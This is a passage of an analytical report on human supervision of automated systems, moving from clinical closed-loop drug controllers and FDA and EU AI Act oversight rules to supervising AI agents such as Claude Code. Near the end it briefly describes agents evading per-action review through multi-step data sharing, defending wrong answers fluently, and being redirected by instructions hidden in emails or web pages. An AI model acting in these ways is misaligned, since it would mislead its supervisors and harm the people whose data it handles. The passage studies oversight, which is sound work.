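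When a controller acts by itself, the supervisor's usual error is failing to intervene, so the closest image-reading result is the one about cancers that the AI did not mark. Readers searched less thoroughly when the software gave no warning, and a nurse might similarly check a patient less closely when no alarm is sounding. But the size of the effect, a fall from 71% to 39%, cannot be used to predict what would happen with a pump, because the readers had to find something subtle in a still image, whereas a patient whose blood pressure is falling may soon look ill.

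Feedback makes some controller errors easier to catch. If the algorithm gives too little vasopressor, blood pressure stays low, which anyone can see on the monitor. A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram, by contrast, may not find out for years. But feedback doesn't help clinicians detect a faulty sensor or internal bleeding that the controller is masking.

A radiologist can look at an image again before signing the report, but a clinician supervising an automatic control system may have only a few minutes to notice a fault, work out what is wrong and take over. None of the diagnostic experiments measured that last step. A finding that 90% of nurses noticed a failing pump, for example, would not show whether they set a safe dose afterwards.

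The error rates also differ. Dratsch's radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 cases, while a nurse might see one serious controller fault in a year. The vigilance studies suggest that rare faults would be harder to catch. But a nurse who works with the same system for a year has time to learn when it performs poorly, and an experiment with 50 mammograms doesn't allow that.

### When corrections add errors

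Even an alert supervisor can add more errors than they correct when a machine is already accurate. In a hypothetical example, a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A supervisor reviews them all, corrects 6 of the 10 errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the 990 correct decisions. That leaves 4 of the machine's errors and adds about 10 new ones, so the total rises from 10 to about 14.

The supervisor in this example finds most of the errors and leaves 99% of the correct decisions alone. But there are 99 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones, so a 1% rate of unnecessary overrides outweighs a high rate of useful ones.

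Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects and w the share of its correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly overrides. Supervision reduces the number of errors when

c × e > w × (1 − e)

With the figures above, the left side is 0.006 and the right side is 0.0099. The supervisor would have to wrongly override no more than about 0.6% of correct decisions to break even. The same supervisor would improve a less accurate machine:

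| Machine's errors per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Correct decisions wrongly overridden | Final errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The break-even point is about 16 errors per 1,000. A hospital could therefore introduce a supervisor for good reasons, then keep the supervisor after a software update had made supervision harmful. The hospital would not notice the harm if it counted only the errors the supervisor caught.

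Counting errors can also understate the value of supervision, because some errors do much more harm than others. If each of the machine's errors does twice as much harm as an unnecessary override, the original 10 errors count as 20 units of harm. After supervision, the 4 remaining errors count as 8 and the unnecessary overrides as about 10, for a total of about 18. Supervision would then slightly reduce harm even though it increases the number of errors. The case for a supervisor would be much stronger if the machine occasionally gave a fatal overdose.

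An unnecessary override of a closed-loop system can last a long time, so its duration also matters. Suppose a controller keeps blood pressure in range 90% of the time and a nurse manages 70%. If the nurse takes over because of a harmless blip and leaves the system off for an hour, the patient spends about 12 fewer minutes in range. Making the system easy to switch back on would reduce that loss without asking the nurse to be less cautious.

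Supervisors help most when they have information the machine lacks. In the French fluid study, for example, anaesthesiologists refused doses mostly because the signal was invalid. An anaesthesiologist who has only the same valid reading as the software and disagrees on a hunch is more likely to be wrong.

It also helps if the machine can flag its doubtful decisions. Suppose it flags 100 of the 1,000 decisions, including 8 of its 10 errors. A supervisor who reviews only those 100, with the same skill as before, corrects about 5 errors and wrongly overrides about 1 correct decision. Total errors fall from 10 to about 6, with a tenth of the work. The flagged cases would probably be harder than average, so the supervisor might wrongly override more of them, but the benefit would disappear only if they overrode about 5% of the correct decisions flagged. The two errors that the machine did not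 flag would go unreviewed.

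## Rules for supervision, and how far they fit AI agents

A supervisor can do more good when the machine shows what it is doing, stops safely and provides the information needed to continue manually. Regulators have tried to get manufacturers to build such machines. FDA's recommendations are detailed but voluntary. The European Union's rules are short and legally binding, but they will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028. It is unclear how much either would help someone supervising an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools.

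### What FDA asks of a closed-loop system

FDA's 2023 guidance builds on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers. The standard covers alarms, fallback modes and data logging, and gives engineers common measures of control, such as how far a system overshoots its target and how long it takes to settle. Manufacturers can use an equivalent method instead. Much of FDA's additional guidance on supervision concerns transfers of control between the machine and a person.

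Entrance criteria are the information a system needs before automatic control begins. For the blood-pressure infusion, they might include a target, the strength of the drug in the syringe and a clean signal from the artery. Exit criteria are the information the system gives the user when automatic control ends. If the sensor comes loose and the pump carries on at a fixed rate, FDA wants the screen to show why this happened, how to fix it, how much drug the patient has received and how the vital signs have changed. If the screen also shows that the rate rose from 4 ml an hour at noon to the current 12 ml an hour, a nurse knows the patient may have been getting worse before the sensor failed, which she couldn't tell from the current rate alone.

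When the nurse switches automatic control back on, the system should prompt her to enter any doses she gave by hand in the meantime. Otherwise it could exceed a limit on the total dose.

FDA also wants users to be able to see which mode is active and when it changes, because a machine in fallback mode can appear to be working normally. For example, an insulin pump in Safe Basal keeps delivering insulin, so a user who misses the alert might assume the algorithm is still correcting their glucose.

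Designers of a fallback mode should consider how long users take to react and whether they can reach the controls. The right fallback also depends on the treatment. Sedasys stopped the propofol when a patient stopped breathing, because too little sedation was safer than too much. Stopping norepinephrine could make a patient's blood pressure collapse within minutes, so a pump that holds its last rate gives the nurse more time. But holding the rate is a bad choice if the fault has already pushed it too high.

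The guidance also addresses Bainbridge's worry that a controller can hide a patient's decline by compensating for it. FDA recommends displaying current and past doses, with an alarm if necessary, and warning the user when the pump has been at its maximum for longer than expected. That warning may come late for a patient who is bleeding slowly. The dose history would show the problem earlier, but only if somebody looks at it or the designer has set an alarm for a steady rise in the dose.

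### Testing the supervisor along with the machine

FDA acknowledges that manufacturers cannot always predict how people will misuse automation until people use it in realistic conditions. It therefore recommends that clinical studies record what users do when a fault occurs and the system enters a fallback mode. Most of the trials described earlier focused on how well the machine held its target. The unfinished Sedasys study of responses to alarms would have supplied some of the missing evidence.

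Manufacturers can also test users in a simulator. In one version, the real device treats a computer model of a patient, so researchers can disconnect a sensor or simulate a haemorrhage without endangering anyone. FDA notes that a simulator may not reproduce the errors people make with automation in real work, in which case manufacturers may need to test the device in actual use. Participants should get the same training as ordinary users, because researchers would learn little about other users by testing specially prepared nurses.

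FDA suggests that training let people experience automation failures, missed alerts and their own complacency. This is sensible because a nurse who has been fooled by a plausible reading may check the next one. But the vigilance experiments suggest that good performance in a simulator with frequent faults may not last through a year without faults.

According to Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, FDA added further risks and examples of devices to the final version of the guidance at manufacturers' request.

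The guidance, however, gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. FDA advises manufacturers to discuss the design and testing of a learned controller with the agency. It does ask them to describe the model and how they trained it, and to show that the data represent the intended patients.

FDA gives more detail about other kinds of controller. If a manufacturer designs a controller from a mathematical model of the body, it can use the model to examine how the controller should behave. A manufacturer that turns a clinical guideline into rules can check the evidence behind each rule. FDA gives the example of a study in which staff adjusted an infusion once an hour according to a table. If a controller applies the same table more often, the manufacturer has to consider whether the more frequent adjustments affect safety. A learned controller may have no rule or model that a reviewer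 can examine this way.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A law firm's annotated text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reprints the Act with the 2026 changes marked. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

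- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

A separate article requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

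These duties overlap with FDA's recommendations but leave much more to the designer. For example, Article 14 requires a safe halt but does not specify what the screen should show the nurse at that moment. This is understandable, since the law also covers recruitment software and border control. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and delays in writing them were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

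Some of the controllers described in this report may fall outside Article 14. The Act's introduction excludes software that only carries out rules people have written, so a simple proportional-integral controller probably does not count as AI. Software that has learned to recognise eye disease clearly counts as AI. Controllers that use expert rules or search for the best sequence of doses are harder to classify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, includes expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation in a new list of AI types, which suggests that at least some of these controllers could count as AI.

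The Act usually classes the medical devices it covers as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that only a narrow group may fall outside that category, such as certain low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify without an outside body.

### When it reaches medical devices

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of these duties for AI in medical devices by a year.

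| Date | What the amended AI Act provides |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties product law can replace |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses the Act lists separately in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices and other listed products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

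Manufacturers had hoped to avoid the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (December 2025) included a change to the AI Act's list of product laws. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the change would have moved medical devices to a part of the list where the high-risk duties apply only if the Commission adopts a further act imposing them. The negotiators who settled the Omnibus in May 2026 made that change for machinery but not for medical devices. MedTech Europe, the industry association, complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that this was not the outcome it had sought.

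The Omnibus still allows the Commission to limit individual duties, including those in Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. Parliament may want to go further. On 3 December 2026, its health committee supported removing duplicate requirements for AI medical devices and asked the Commission for rules tailored to them, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wanted health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Parliament and the member states could still change the committee's position.

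The law also exempts some older designs from the high-risk duties. If a company sells the first unit of a ventilator with an AI mode in July 2028, it can keep selling new units of that model after August without meeting those duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The 2030 deadline might end this exemption earlier for a public hospital, depending on whether the law treats the hospital as a public authority. A nurse could therefore supervise one ventilator covered by Article 14 and an exempt one in the next bed.

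### A supervisor on paper

A law can require a supervisor without making supervision effective. A hospital could appoint a trained nurse, give her a stop button and then assign her so many patients that she rarely looks at the machine. The hospital would have a named person to hold responsible if something went wrong, but its patients would be little safer.

The duty to keep supervisors aware of automation bias seems a particularly weak safeguard. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating a language model's output critically, but faulty advice still lowered their scores.

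FDA answers part of this objection well: if a device's instructions rely on the user to recognise a danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. Printing "monitor the patient continuously" in the manual is not enough. If nurses in the test fail to notice a drifting sensor, the company has to improve the alarm, limit the dose or find some other protection. Article 14 also puts the duty on the designer first, and requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

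Such tests have limits. If 15 nurses try a device and all respond correctly to a fault, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With 60 nurses, it could still be about 5%. Participants also know they are in a test. A manufacturer can design the display and the training, but it cannot stop a hospital from later cutting its night staff.

EU law addresses staffing more directly by requiring hospitals to provide competent, well-supported supervisors, but an inspector would have to decide how much support is enough. The Omnibus softened a separate, general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

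The FDA recommends that devices log changes of mode and the number of times clinicians intervene. A hospital could use these logs to measure how long staff take to respond to a fault on a Sunday night, and change its staffing if they respond too slowly. Regulators could ask manufacturers to collect the same figures from many hospitals, because records from ordinary use would provide far more information than a single test before sale.

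### From a pump to an agent

So far, the EU has done little specifically about supervising agents. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in its codes for the organisations that certify AI systems. The code helps determine which organisations may assess such a system, but it gives no instructions for supervising one. Article 14 could still apply to an agent if its use is high-risk.

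A hospital might ask an agent to rebook 200 outpatients after a consultant falls ill. The agent would read the patients' records, look for free slots, cancel the old appointments and send messages. Its supervisor would have less information to work from than the supervisor of the blood-pressure infusion.

| What helps the supervisor | Blood-pressure infusion | Rebooking agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
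| One measured variable | Mean arterial pressure | No single number covers speed, urgency and patients' needs |
| A set target | 70 mmHg | Partly: everyone needs a new date, but who should go first? |
| Bounded actions | A drug rate between zero and a maximum | Partly: the hospital can restrict its tools, but messages can contain almost anything |
| A known safe state | Usually, once designers have chosen one for the drug | Not always: stopping halfway may leave patients without appointments |
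| Time to intervene | Often minutes | From no time at all to several days, depending on the action |

The lack of a single measured variable is probably the most serious problem. A count of rebooked patients could reach 200 while someone with suspected cancer waits three months. The hospital could add more measures, such as the longest wait among urgent patients, but it would have to think of them beforehand. Clinical targets can mislead too, as the ventilator trials showed, but intensive care staff have decades of experience with the ways a patient can be sick despite a normal reading.

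Feedback also does less to correct an agent's mistakes. If a pump gives slightly too much norepinephrine, the patient's blood pressure rises and the controller reduces the rate. But if an agent misreads a referral letter and books the patient into the wrong clinic, the booking system still shows a valid appointment. The agent may then build on the error by cancelling a scan that seems unnecessary.

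Even a low error rate matters over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously wrong. The chance of at least one serious error is 33%. A supervisor who spent ten seconds approving each action would need 67 minutes in total and would have little time to look anything up before each approval.

The limits FDA recommends for drugs are easier to adapt. A manufacturer can cap the delivery rate, the total dose and how quickly the rate changes. A hospital could let the agent cancel no more than 20 appointments before a person checks them. If the agent had misunderstood the instructions, the mistake would then affect at most 20 patients instead of 200, even if nobody was watching.

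Software also offers some protections that clinical care does not, because a clinician cannot pause a haemorrhage or return a patient to an earlier state. The hospital can run the whole task on a copy of the booking system and inspect the result before changing a real appointment. It can hold outgoing messages for an hour so the supervisor has time to cancel them. An agent that edits computer code can work on a separate copy, which the programmer can discard.

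A supervisor might therefore decide how closely to watch an action based on whether it can be undone. Drafting a message needs little attention because nobody has received it yet. Sending it to 200 worried patients needs more, and so does deleting the only copy of a record. This would focus the supervisor's attention better than treating every action alike, provided the software can reliably identify which actions can't be undone.

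### How people supervise a coding agent

Some of the best data on how people supervise AI agents come from Anthropic, which sells one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's AI models. Many involved Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. By default, a user has to approve each action, but can let the agent proceed without asking.

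The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study, gives the figures for experienced users and for interruptions, when a user stops the agent while it is working.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
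| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions or more) |
| Rate of interruptions | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users thus approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* emphasises the rise in interruptions, whereas The Decoder says the users did not intervene much more often. The interruption rate rose by four percentage points, which nearly doubled it, so both descriptions are defensible.

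The figures do not look like simple complacency, since complacent users would presumably interrupt less, but they do not prove that experience made people better supervisors. Some of the increase may come from users turning off approvals, because they then have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad step that they could otherwise have rejected when asked. Experienced users also seem to set more ambitious tasks, which could give them more to correct. And people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the figures would leave them out, just as data from active insulin-pump users leave out people who gave up the pump.

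Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, copy published by The Greek Courier) attributes the gradual rise in automatic approval to growing trust, but acknowledges that it may partly reflect users changing the default settings to suit themselves. A programmer who finds the approval prompts annoying might turn them off without trusting the agent any more than before.

Most of this supervision covers short stretches of work. A typical turn, in which the agent works on one request before stopping, lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Reviewing a large set of changes after 45 minutes is a very different job for a programmer from reading the result of 45 seconds of work.

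Anthropic suggests that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". As evidence, it cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. But a programmer can reasonably refuse to leave an agent alone with a task it fails half the time. The five hours are also a person's working time, so they can't be compared directly with 45 minutes of an agent's work.

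Approval rates are no better as a measure of good supervision. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. That is higher than the 80% of fluid doses that French anaesthesiologists accepted, but the comparison is of little use without knowing how many requests deserved approval. If two requests in 100 would cause harm, the seven that users refuse might include both or neither.

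Reviewing actions one at a time can also miss a problem that develops over several steps. An agent might copy a patient list into a folder, then share the folder with a supplier for an apparently unrelated reason. Each request could seem harmless to a busy supervisor. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its study: for other companies' agents, it could examine single actions but not reconstruct the sequence. It could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, but that is only one product, and its users can often run the code to see whether it works, while hospital administrators have no similarly quick way to check a rebooked clinic.

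According to *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), the study found that Claude Code often limits its own autonomy by asking the user to clarify. This is similar to a machine flagging its doubtful decisions, which can make supervision much more efficient. The benefit depends on whether the agent asks when it is about to make a mistake, and it would not ask about a mistake it was confident in.

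According to the same summary, Anthropic wants policymakers to focus on making sure people can intervene rather than on imposing rigid controls. The company has a commercial interest in that position, but the clinical cases partly support it, since asking a clinician to approve every small change in a vasopressor dose would make little sense. The cases also show that some rigid controls are useful, because Sedasys's dose limits and lockouts worked whether or not the nurse was paying attention.

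### Clinical lessons and untested analogies

Some of the clinical evidence applies fairly directly to agents because it concerns how people behave more than how pumps work. The physicians who followed faulty advice from ChatGPT were reviewing a language model's output, as an agent's supervisor does. Researchers had planted the errors in short written cases, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital office or a software company. But people who miss errors in a diagnosis are unlikely to catch nearly all the errors in a long list of file changes.

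Experience with the MiniMed 670G is another reason to expect trouble with constant approval requests. Many users abandoned its automatic mode because the sensor took too much work. Users of AI agents may likewise turn off permission prompts that become tiresome. The rise in automatic approval fits that explanation, but it also fits the possibility that users have correctly learned when the agent is reliable. Asking people why they changed the setting would be an easy way to start separating the two explanations.

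FDA's design recommendations are a less certain guide. It seems sensible for an agent not to start without the information it needs, and to leave a clear account of unfinished work when it stops. In the booking example, that account would list the patients who had lost an appointment and not yet received another. If the supervisor rebooked some of them by hand, the agent would need a record of those changes before resuming, much as an infusion controller needs a record of a manual dose. But these are analogies, and the clinical trials in this report did not test whether such features made supervisors better at catching errors, even for pumps.

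Agents also create problems with no close equivalent in the clinical cases. An agent can give a fluent explanation of why its wrong answer is correct, which a faulty blood-pressure sensor cannot do. Somebody can also hide instructions in an email or web page to make an agent that reads it do something its user never requested. Medical devices face hackers too, and the FDA includes cybersecurity among the hazards manufacturers should consider, but an agent may have to read untrusted text all day to do its job.

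Researchers could test supervisors of AI agents more easily than supervisors of anaesthesia systems. A company could insert one harmless but clearly unauthorised request into each of 10,000 sessions and block the action if the user approves it. It could show half the users a summary of the agent's earlier actions and compare how often each group refused. With 5,000 sessions in each group, it could measure the difference to within about two percentage points. Users would have to agree to take part, and knowing that a test request might appear would probably make them more careful than usual, so the results would probably overestimate how often they normally refuse such requests.
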